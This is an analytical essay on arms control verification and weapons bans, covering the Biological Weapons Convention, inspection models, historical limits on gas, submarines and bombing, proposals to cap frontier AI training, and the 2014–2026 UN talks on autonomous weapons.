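After the Soviet collapse, the treaty's members tried to add the missing checks. Government experts had identified 21 possible measures by September 1993, according to CBW Events, a service that reports on the treaty's meetings. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. The draft would have required states to declare certain laboratories and plants, accept occasional visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations.

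In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiator said the draft would put national security and confidential business information at risk while doing little to catch cheats. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned without a result.

The American objection had some force. Someone can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria in ordinary equipment and then sterilise the equipment, so a visit to a declared site might find nothing. Supporters answered that the protocol never promised certainty. They said it would have forced a cheating state to work at undeclared sites, without the cover a declared site provides, and would have given other states a way to ask questions before making a public accusation. The protocol would probably have hindered a country trying to repeat the Soviet programme, but it would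 not have hindered one with a single small hidden laboratory.

The BWC's members did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022, when they created a working group on strengthening the treaty. The group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) sets out a mandate that covers seven topics, including compliance and verification, and requires the group to decide by consensus, so any member of the treaty can block the result.

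CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by late August delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on about 93.5% of the text. A state may abandon all of this provisional agreement if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. China, by contrast, said in November 2025 that it wanted a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism, according to CBW Events.

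Even if states agreed to the whole draft, it would create another working group to discuss verification, not a team of inspectors. Much of the August argument was about that group's agenda. A United Nations transcript records a compromise under which the group would discuss prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery.

The working group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the group that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, according to *The Brussels Times' UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons (2026)*. Anything the group agrees on will go to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that "the whole process risks imploding" without agreement.

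### Why access frightens the honest

States often refuse inspections that would reassure their rivals. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because an inspector who can see enough to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons can also see how to attack it. A state may therefore keep inspectors out even if it is obeying the rules.

Coe and Vaynman build a model in which one state might secretly arm and another watches it. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, their condition for a deal that the first state won't secretly break is:

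[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by keeping the deal, so it is also the most the watching state can offer as a reward. G is what the cheat gains from having the weapon rather than being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the net temptation to cheat.

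As an invented example, suppose that S is 10, G is 50, k is 2 and λ is 10% a year. The temptation is then 3, and the deal holds if the chance of detection is at least 22% a year. If the cheat can work twice as fast, so that λ is 20%, the temptation rises to 8 and the required chance of detection to 75%.

Besides that minimum level of access, there is a maximum, above which the watching state learns so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. If the maximum is 60%, inspections can support a deal with the slow cheat but not with the fast one. When states' own intelligence, such as satellites or spies, gives them the minimum access, as it did for battleships, they need no inspectors and the problem doesn't arise.

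The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the host could allow more access until cheating could not succeed. This assumes that enough access will reveal any violation, which is reasonable for missiles but much less so for bacteria.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections because some of its stocks had fallen to "a dangerously low level" and its safety depended on nobody knowing. In Iraq, the office that hid weapons work also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed people in inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to palaces and security offices.

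The Iraqi case supports the claim about Saddam's motives better than the claim that full access would have prevented the 2003 war. Inspectors returned in November 2002, carried out hundreds of inspections, including at presidential sites, and found no stockpiles. The United States still invaded four months after their return, so its government may have wanted more than reassurance about weapons.

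### Which technologies states can inspect

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the problem is worse for some weapons than for others because of two properties of the underlying technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use it. States need closer inspection when distinguishability is low, and inspection is more dangerous to accept when integration is high, because inspectors would see much else besides the weapon.

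| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Modest prospects, with little or limited inspection: warships |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects, with close inspection: nuclear technology | The "dead zone": cyber weapons |

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had no inspections. Spies could tell a battleship from a freighter, so countries could check compliance without touring shipyards, which would have revealed much more than the battleships. Nuclear plants need inspections because a plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. But inspectors learn little about the host's tanks or aircraft. West Germany worried in 1967 that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but those secrets were about nuclear technology. It also saw an advantage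 in showing Moscow that it wasn't building a bomb.

Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" of technologies for which checking compliance requires access so deep that it reveals too much. They include cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement they find in this group, and its lack of verification fits their argument.

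Space weapons are their best test because the technology moved from one cell to another. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence agencies were confident that they could spot an orbiting bomb. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections of satellites. During the 1970s satellites spread into routine military operations and commerce, and spacecraft became able to approach and dock with one another, which can be used to repair a satellite or to wreck it.

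The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. It is hard to blame the failure on bad relations alone, because the same two governments signed SALT II in June 1979, while the first of these talks was making no progress. By the mid-1980s, however, the Reagan administration had reasons besides verification to refuse a ban, since it wanted to develop space-based missile defences and an anti-satellite weapon of its own.

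### How far to trust the table

Vaynman and Volpe cover 24 weapon technologies, which they split into 29 cases because some changed over time. Such broad coverage is much better than picking a few famous treaties, but the scores depend on judgement. The researchers weigh several features to rate each property high or low, and they choose the year in which a technology changes cell. Only two cases fall in the most promising cell, and one of them is space technology before 1970.

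The categories are also broad. Conventional explosives count as one technology, so the table can't explain why states banned landmines but not ordinary artillery shells. And some failures are weak evidence about verification because few governments wanted a treaty in the first place, as with military motor vehicles.

The two studies, which share an author, explain differently why SALT I succeeded after a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence could already identify the main Soviet space-launch sites in 1962, but the Soviet Union then used the same rockets and pads for spacecraft and weapons. By 1971 the missiles were kept in silos, unlike the space rockets, which made the two easier to tell apart. Both changes probably helped, but we can't separate their effects from a single case.

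Two papers read the inspections of Germany after the First World War differently. Coe and Vaynman cite British and French officials who thought the inspections worked. Vaynman and Volpe quote a historian who found that inspectors struggled to tell civilian from military machinery, and that the firm Rheinmetall disguised artillery production as railway work. The officials had less information than the historian about what the inspectors had missed.

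Vaynman and Volpe left out components, means of production, and enabling technologies, which improve weapons without being weapons themselves. Semiconductors, electricity and high-performance computers would all have fallen in the dead zone. Including them would have given the theory undeserved support, because states have hardly tried to limit such things for arms control.

The omission affects how well the study applies to AI, which Vaynman and Volpe themselves describe as an enabling technology. They expect AI to fall in the dead zone and suggest that states regulate behaviour they can observe instead of capabilities they can't. This extrapolation is reasonable, but none of their 24 technologies is a direct test of it, and it assumes that nobody will find a way to check AI systems without exposing secrets.

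### What the United States and Russia can still check

New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. An inspector could pick a missile, and the host would open it to show how many warheads it carried, with covers hiding their design. These inspections provided the warhead counts that satellites could not provide under SALT. The two governments also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when missiles moved.

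Most of this checking had stopped before New START expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections paused in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the transparency arrangements in 2023, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes.

*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. Formal talks had still not begun by late September, and no nuclear arms control treaty between the two countries remains in effect, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). In November, Presidents Putin, Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National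 Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, but a statement of that kind gives no one the right to inspect anything.

The United States and Russia still have their satellites and other intelligence, but the promises they made in New START not to interfere with those satellites or hide weapons from them have lapsed. Their 1988 agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile launches does not depend on New START. OPCW inspectors can still visit chemical plants in both countries, and an international network of seismic stations monitors for nuclear tests. None of these can show how many warheads a missile carries, so either government could add warheads to its existing missiles without the other being able to count them.

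## Why did some bans hold, and do the reasons apply to AI?

Inspections can't explain every ban that lasted. Nobody inspects armies for blinding lasers, and no inspectors monitored Britain and Germany in the Second World War, when both held large stocks of poison gas but didn't use them on the battlefield. Three studies examine broader reasons.

Scharre and Lamberth sort the reasons some bans held into two groups, desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how governments weigh a weapon's military value against its horror, which includes cruel wounds, harm to civilians and danger to the political order. A ban is more feasible when it is clear what is banned, armies can comply in practice, each side can see what the other is doing, and few states have to agree.

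Their summary table has 44 entries, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to New START, but they give no rule for choosing the cases. They count a limit, written or unwritten, as a success if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used, even if some states broke it or it lasted only for a time.

Two lawyers ask narrower questions. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, Watts (2015) mainly asks which weapons governments will agree to regulate at all. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) asks which bans governments enacted and largely kept. Crootof identifies eight traits from about nine kinds of weapon.

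| | Scharre and Lamberth | Watts | Crootof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | The most important factor | Perhaps the most important, especially if the weapon reaches enemies that others can't | Bans on very effective weapons usually fail, unless another weapon does the same job |
| Suffering | Counts in favour of a limit | A limit is less likely if field hospitals can already treat the wounds | The allegation adds little, because campaigners make it about almost every weapon |
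| Newness | Easier to give up, harder to define well | Mixed record, but wide deployment makes a ban much harder | An earlier rule helps, unless the weapon has since become more useful |
| Public pressure | Can stigmatise a weapon | Helps | Helps, but is far from decisive |
| Who joins | The fewer states needed, the better | Not a separate factor | Numbers matter, and so does whether the weapon's makers and users join |

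Watts adds that powerful people often try to suppress weapons that threaten their position, and rarely succeed. In 1139 a church council banned using crossbows against Christians, plausibly because a barely trained commoner could kill a knight with one. By the end of the century crossbows were widely used.

The three studies disagree most about chemical weapons, which are the main counterexample to the idea that states only give up weapons they don't need. Watts thinks gas never offered much military advantage. Crootof says it proved useful in many situations and treats the ban as an exception. Scharre and Lamberth point out that even the threat of gas forces soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to breathe and aim, but add that governments in the Second World War knew gas would not change the outcome. The value of gas seems to depend on the opponent. Japan used gas against China,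 which had none, but gas would have achieved much less against an army that had both masks and gas.

Watts also finds that states that have widely deployed a weapon will sometimes accept limits on its use but not a ban, while Scharre and Lamberth find that limits on use tend to collapse in war. These findings are compatible, because limits on use may be easier to agree on than a ban but harder to keep.

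### Submarines and merchant ships

The duty to warn a merchant ship and save its crew came from older law for surface warships, which treated merchant sailors as civilians. A submarine could hardly comply, because it was extremely vulnerable on the surface and had no room for another ship's crew.

German submarines mostly obeyed the rule in the first months of the First World War. But Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913. Winston Churchill, the navy minister, told Parliament that the guns were purely defensive and that the ships would not fight warships. The merchant captains had instructions to fire on any submarine obviously pursuing them with hostile intentions. A German commander who surfaced to give a warning therefore risked his boat.

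In February 1915 Germany declared a war zone around the British Isles and said it would sink merchant ships there without warning. In May one of its submarines torpedoed the liner Lusitania, killing more than 1,000 people. American protests led Germany to show some restraint again, but it abandoned all limits in January 1917.

Governments repeated the old rule in treaties in 1930 and 1936 without solving the problem. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered German submarines to follow the rule. But merchant ships could by then radio a submarine's position to British warships, and within weeks Germany was allowing attacks without warning in several situations. The United States Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The rule failed because obeying it meant giving up the stealth that made submarines useful.

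### Why bombing spread and gas did not

The 1907 rule on bombing protected only "undefended" places, so Germany could argue in 1939 that bombing Warsaw, a defended city, was legal. Poland also had little ability to bomb Germany in return. Germany was more careful with Britain, which could retaliate. Germany, Britain and France had all accepted an American appeal not to bomb civilians.

This restraint wore away in steps. Britain at first attacked only ships. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam, but Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead. Britain then began bombing oil, rail and industrial targets in German cities, with bombers so inaccurate that they hit the cities indiscriminately. On 24 August several German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and Germany began the Blitz.

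Scharre and Lamberth use an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling to explain why gas did not follow the same path. A focal point is a limit so obvious that enemies can settle on it without talking, and "no gas" is one. Allowing some gas would raise questions about how much, where and against whom, and a rule allowing bombs only on military targets raised similar questions. Governments could also keep gas in central stores, so using it took a decision by leaders, whereas a lost bomber crew could break the bombing rule by accident.

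Bombing and gas also differed in how much commanders expected from them. Britain had invested heavily in long-range bombers, on the theory that attacks on cities would break civilian morale. It planned to use gas only in an emergency, such as a German invasion. The limit on gas probably held partly because "no gas" was a clear rule, but it might not have lasted if either side had thought gas could win the war.

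### Do complete bans last longer?

Scharre and Lamberth conclude from cases like these that complete bans usually outlast rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. They say the 1980 rules on landmines and incendiary weapons, which tried to keep both away from civilians, were generally "a miserable failure".

*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a 2015 comment in the Yale Law Journal, favors the stricter 1996 rules on mines over an outright ban as a model for autonomous weapons. But those rules failed to restrain Russia in Ukraine.

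Scharre and Lamberth recognise exceptions. The treaties on mines and cluster munitions sound absolute but have complicated definitions. The American and Soviet missile treaties had complicated rules throughout, but only two governments had to agree on them, and the rules covered peacetime arsenals, not decisions made in combat.

Whether a rule counts as complete also depends on how one describes it. The laser protocol is a complete ban on lasers designed to blind, but a partial limit on battlefield lasers. The submarine rule could be called a complete ban on sinking merchant ships without warning. Anyone who already knows which rules lasted will be tempted to describe those rules as complete.

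It may be more useful to ask whether an army can comply by leaving the weapon in storage. An army obeys a gas ban by never issuing the shells, but a submarine commander had to decide at every encounter whether to obey the limits on submarine warfare. Scharre and Lamberth make a related prediction that if armies use lasers for other purposes and blind people incidentally, deliberate blinding will quickly follow.

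### What a few dozen cases can show

The three lists of factors fit the historical record well, but that is weaker evidence for them than it appears. Crootof lists nearly as many traits as kinds of weapon and, as she acknowledges, doesn't say how much each trait matters. A researcher who can weigh that many traits freely can explain almost any outcome. The studies also aren't independent, because they cover many of the same treaties and Scharre and Lamberth built their model on the other two studies.

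Researchers also judge military value with knowledge that the negotiators lacked. In 1899 delegates at The Hague rejected a Russian proposal to ban submarines, which many of them expected to be useful only for defending coasts. A government deciding about AI today has to judge its military value with similarly limited knowledge.

Success is also hard to judge. Scharre and Lamberth rate the Biological Weapons Convention as generally successful with some exceptions, including the vast Soviet programme. They also count Japan's near-abandonment of firearms for about 250 years as a success, but explain that the country had almost no wars to use them in. The government's control of gunmaking may therefore have held back very few people who wanted guns.

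Most lasting bans cover weapons that armies could easily do without, such as weapons on the moon or bullets that leave fragments invisible to X-rays. The best evidence about a highly valued weapon comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, though many people in the 1960s expected 25 to 30. But nuclear weapons are hard to build, and the treaty lets its five most powerful members keep theirs.

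The record disproves the claim that states never give up a useful weapon, and it shows in detail how particular rules broke down, but it can't provide odds for a new treaty. Forecasts test the lists more fairly than explanations of old treaties do, and both lawyers made one. Crootof predicted that a complete ban on autonomous weapons was unlikely to succeed. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, thought states were unlikely to accept specific rules on them in the immediate future.

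### Applying the factors to AI

In 2023, Henry Kissinger, who negotiated SALT I, and the political scientist Graham Allison listed three differences between nuclear weapons and AI. As *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* summarises them, private companies lead AI development, AI is digital and needs no comparable physical infrastructure, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Kissinger and Allison still urged the United States to begin serious talks with China.

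A technology's civilian value may also affect whether a ban holds. An army that gives up landmines loses only a weapon, but a country that gives up a class of AI models may also lose their uses in medicine and business. Scharre and Lamberth reply that states have limited military uses of general-purpose technologies before. Governments made rules about bombing without restricting civilian aviation, and banned gas without closing the chemical industry.

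This is a good answer for a limit on military uses of AI, but it doesn't help with a cap on training, which restricts the civilian product itself. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a paper on how such a cap should end, therefore compares the cap partly with environmental treaties, under which countries also give up short-term economic gains. Their record is mixed. The ozone treaties worked well, but by September 2025 only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris climate agreement had submitted the emissions plans due that February.

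AI changes so fast that any technical definition is risky. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that early rules do better when they target what a weapon is for, as the laser protocol does, and leave out details that engineers may soon change. Acting early also helps because armies give up weapons more easily when they don't yet depend on them. But people often recognise a weapon's horror only after it has been used, as with gas and nuclear weapons, and by then armies may rely on it.

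Private development of AI seems a smaller obstacle to limits than Kissinger and Allison suggest. Companies own most of the chemical plants that the Chemical Weapons Convention covers, and governments enforce the treaty against those companies through national law. A government can fine or close a company much more easily than it can coerce another state.

AI companies have a large financial interest in how officials write and relax a limit, and Finke expects them to work hard to meet any condition for lifting one, whatever its purpose. Not all of them oppose limits, though. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they would favour slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

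The number of states that would have to agree depends on what they want to limit. Almost any government or company can build a small model, so a rule on small models would need nearly every state to agree. Training a frontier model takes so many specialised chips that a few countries could agree on a cap among themselves.

An agreement between a few countries can break down when others catch up. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it was concerned about North Korea and Iran, which the treaty did not bind. An AI agreement between the United States and China would face the same pressure, possibly sooner, because better algorithms reduce the computing power a newcomer needs.

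A rule of "no AI" would not give states a focal point as "no gas" did. Scharre and Lamberth argue that narrower rules are still possible, since states had no trouble defining a submarine or an aeroplane. They are right that states could define these weapons, but the rules on submarines and bombing were two of the worst failures. These precedents suggest that governments could define a narrow use of AI, but they are little guide to whether governments would respect the limit in a war.

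Even a clear limit may be hard to check. Anyone can understand a rule that only a person may order a nuclear launch, but a rival probably couldn't observe whether a state was obeying it. Scharre and Lamberth make this point about AI in nuclear command systems generally, and Vaynman and Volpe expect a similar problem with AI as a whole.

### Reciprocity and the right to leave

Scharre and Lamberth find that a treaty's legal status has made little or no difference to whether states keep it. They think fear of retaliation matters much more. Britain, France and the Soviet Union accepted the Geneva Protocol's ban on gas only on the condition that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. In the Second World War, Germany murdered civilians with gas in the Holocaust but did not use it against armies that could retaliate with gas.

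Reciprocity would probably do less to enforce a limit on AI training than it did to enforce the ban on gas. A gas attack is obvious, and an army with its own gas can respond within days. If a state secretly trains a forbidden model, others may not find out for months. They could then start training too, but the first state might already have a lead they couldn't close.

A state can also leave a treaty openly. Finke surveyed arms and environmental treaties and found none that would end once a stated goal was achieved. They mostly set out how a single member may withdraw. Several arms treaties allow this when "extraordinary events" threaten a country's supreme interests. North Korea used such a clause to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognise its departure.

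An exit clause makes governments more willing to join but makes their promises less reliable, as the five recent withdrawals from the mine treaty showed. The Washington Naval Treaty let nobody leave before the end of 1936. Finke cites that treaty's relative success as a reason to omit an exit clause when every state capable of building frontier AI has joined.

Finke's own proposal assumes that some capable states stay out. NATO's members and China would cap the computing power used to train a model, without any technical means of shutting down one another's development. A new organisation would spend the first five years working out the conditions under which members could safely raise the cap. These would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe disruption to society and AI systems that escape human control. If members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two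 years or let it end.

The paper considers simpler conditions for lifting the cap and finds problems with each. Members might refuse to accept an expert council's judgement. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence of safety, because models trained under the cap might be much safer than later ones. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an accident deliberately. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the final months preparing to race ahead.

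The proposed five-year term gives the most bargaining power to the member that likes the cap least, because an extension needs agreement. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could approve the move to the next phase, which would reduce the problem but might discourage countries left out of the group from joining.

Members could also withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If an outsider started building one, a member could leave in time to stay ahead of it.

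Four months' notice offers little protection to the countries that stay, though it may suit the one that leaves. The Washington treaty required two years' notice, and a battleship took three years or more to build, so other navies had time to respond before a new ship entered service. A country that already had enough chips could begin training above the cap on the day its notice expired and might finish within a few months.

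## What happened when states tried to restrict autonomous weapons?

Crootof's prediction that a complete ban on autonomous weapons was unlikely to succeed has held up for eleven years. These weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding on each one. Diplomats have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 and agreed on a description and some general principles. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write an instrument, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

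The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 agreement that produced the laser protocol and the older rules on mines. Its members add a protocol for each type of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that accept it. The 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

### Twelve years of talks

Members held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a formal expert group (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). The group's instructions later became a little more concrete. In 2021 members asked it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), meaning passages that could later go into a treaty, a political declaration or something in between.

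Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for the slow pace. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* describes an earlier round of talks in which both objected to treating human control as a critical issue.

From 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft over 30 days of formal meetings. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate from that draft, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

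### Why autonomy is hard to define

A weapon's autonomy depends on its software, so the same hardware can be autonomous one day and not the next. This makes an autonomous weapon harder to identify by inspecting the hardware than a landmine, which an engineer can recognise by taking it apart.

A pilot can steer a small drone with a camera and an explosive charge into a tank by radio. A software update can let the drone lock on to a tank the pilot has picked and follow it for the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts the link. Another update can let it search an area and pick a tank by itself. All three versions look identical, even to an inspector holding the drone.

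The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The September report kept the core of that definition. Its definition excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the talks.

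Under that test, only the drone that picks its own tank is autonomous. The test is harder to apply when a pilot sends the drone to attack any tank it finds in a certain field at dusk. The pilot has chosen a kind of target and a rough time, but not a specific tank, so the drone probably counts as autonomous.

Some autonomous weapons are decades old. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service on warships in 1980, can detect an incoming missile, classify it as a threat and open fire by itself, because a sailor would react too slowly. Hardly any government wants to ban it. Exempting "defensive" weapons from a ban wouldn't solve the problem, since an army can use the same drone to defend a trench or to attack one.

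Requiring a person to approve each attack does not guarantee that the person exercises any judgement. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had classed the aircraft as a missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide. British investigators found that the operators had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

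Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine about a similar problem in Gaza in 2024. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by an AI system before approving it. Israel's military disputed the magazine's account and said its analysts check targets independently. The September definition would cover neither case, because a person approved the specific target.

### Where the line could go

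Many campaigners want to ban weapons that people cannot use under "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Roughly, this means that a commander has to understand what the weapon will treat as a target and what it is likely to encounter, and has to be answerable for the result. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, says that a key part of such control is an adequate understanding of the system's effects, which depends partly on how predictable and reliable the system is.

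A test of meaningful human control could cover cases where the operator is rushed as well as cases where there is no operator. But nobody has agreed how much control is meaningful, so the result depends, as with a purpose test, on who judges. The Pentagon's policy, which dates from 2012, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate.

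Another option is to ban autonomous weapons that target people. This rule would be much clearer and would still allow missile defences. But whenever a drone that targets trucks hit a farmer's pickup, it would raise the same argument that vehicle mines raise under the mine treaty. A software update could also switch the drone's targets from trucks to people.

A third approach permits autonomous weapons but limits what they may target, how long they may operate and over what area. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack tanks on one stretch of road for ten minutes. The commander can first check that no civilians are on the road. If the drone instead patrols a province for two days, what the commander saw at launch is soon out of date.

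The table applies the three lines to invented examples.

| Weapon | Meaningful human control | No targeting of people | Limits on targets, time and area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval gun that shoots down missiles approaching its ship | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Drone that hunts soldiers along one trench for ten minutes | Probably legal | Banned | Probably legal |
| Drone that hunts tanks across a province for two days | Probably banned | Legal | Probably banned |

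The control test and the limits give the same answers here because the limits are largely a measurable way to ensure control. The ban on targeting people comes from a different concern, that a machine should not decide to kill a person, even if it would choose correctly.

Many treaty supporters would combine these lines in two tiers, banning the worst weapons and regulating the rest. The Red Cross, for example, would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users can't predict, and restrict all others.

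The prohibitions would probably hold up better in war than the regulations. An army could obey a prohibition by never installing the software, but it would have to obey the limits on time and area in every attack, as submarine commanders had to obey the limits on them.

### What the September text contains

The text that the group adopted consists mostly of regulation. As 日本時事新聞 summarises it, states should:

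- operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command and control;
- limit the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area as appropriate;
- make sure, where feasible, that someone can stop or disable the weapon;
- guard against bias in data and AI models, and against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

The text also affirms that responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine. But the Red Cross pointed out that the group could not agree on what to prohibit or restrict and had only confirmed general principles of existing law. A ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but did not make it into the final version.

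In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result" when he presented them a week later, according to a machine transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

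States also disagree about what they accepted. The text calls for "control and human judgment". Turkey said in the final session, according to a United Nations transcript, that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. If other governments read them that way, the text's central phrase adds nothing to existing law.

### The case for relying on existing law

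Russia told the September meeting that the law of war fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It agreed that human control matters, but said each state should decide what form that control takes.

In a working paper on 4 November, the United States similarly argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that states could put a non-binding document into practice at once and revise it as technology changed.

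Existing law does cover a good deal. An army may not attack civilians or use a weapon that it can't direct at a military target, whether or not software is involved. A commander must also call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. The law is unclear about how far in advance a person can make that judgement. A commander who launches the two-day drone could claim to have weighed the risks beforehand, and no treaty says whether that is enough.

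Autonomy also has military advantages. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can finish the attack alone doesn't need that link. One operator can send out many such drones, and a machine can react faster than a person to an incoming missile. Russia and the United States both argue that autonomous weapons could also reduce harm to civilians. That is plausible for a weapon that aims more accurately or breaks off an attack when it detects a child, but it depends on how armies choose to program and use the weapons, and neither government has offered to make such features compulsory.

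Supporters of a treaty reply that general principles leave each government to interpret the law for itself. Austria warned in September of a "myriad of national approaches". The Red Cross adds that AI systems may act in ways that neither their developers nor their users can control. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline to launch negotiations and that Pope Leo XIV urged governments to act.

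Several governments have taken positions in between. China told the September meeting that it supported developing rules by consensus, then abstained in October when a UN General Assembly committee voted to call for negotiations. Britain did not join the 50 states, including France and Germany, that asked for a negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), citing the Guardian. Japan said in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate without any human involvement, but preferred "effective rules" to legally binding ones.

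The October vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva on 16 November for the review conference they hold every five years. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports. Members never adopted an agenda.

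Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year, while a less ambitious proposal allowed two years. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published its count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. 日本時事新聞 compares the proposals with the decision.

| | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
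|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Two-year proposal | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Magnus Løvold, a treaty supporter who followed the last night's bargaining, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) how the majority made concessions. On Friday afternoon the draft called for negotiations on a "framework protocol". By about two in the morning it proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and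 no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The conference ended just before five on Saturday 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

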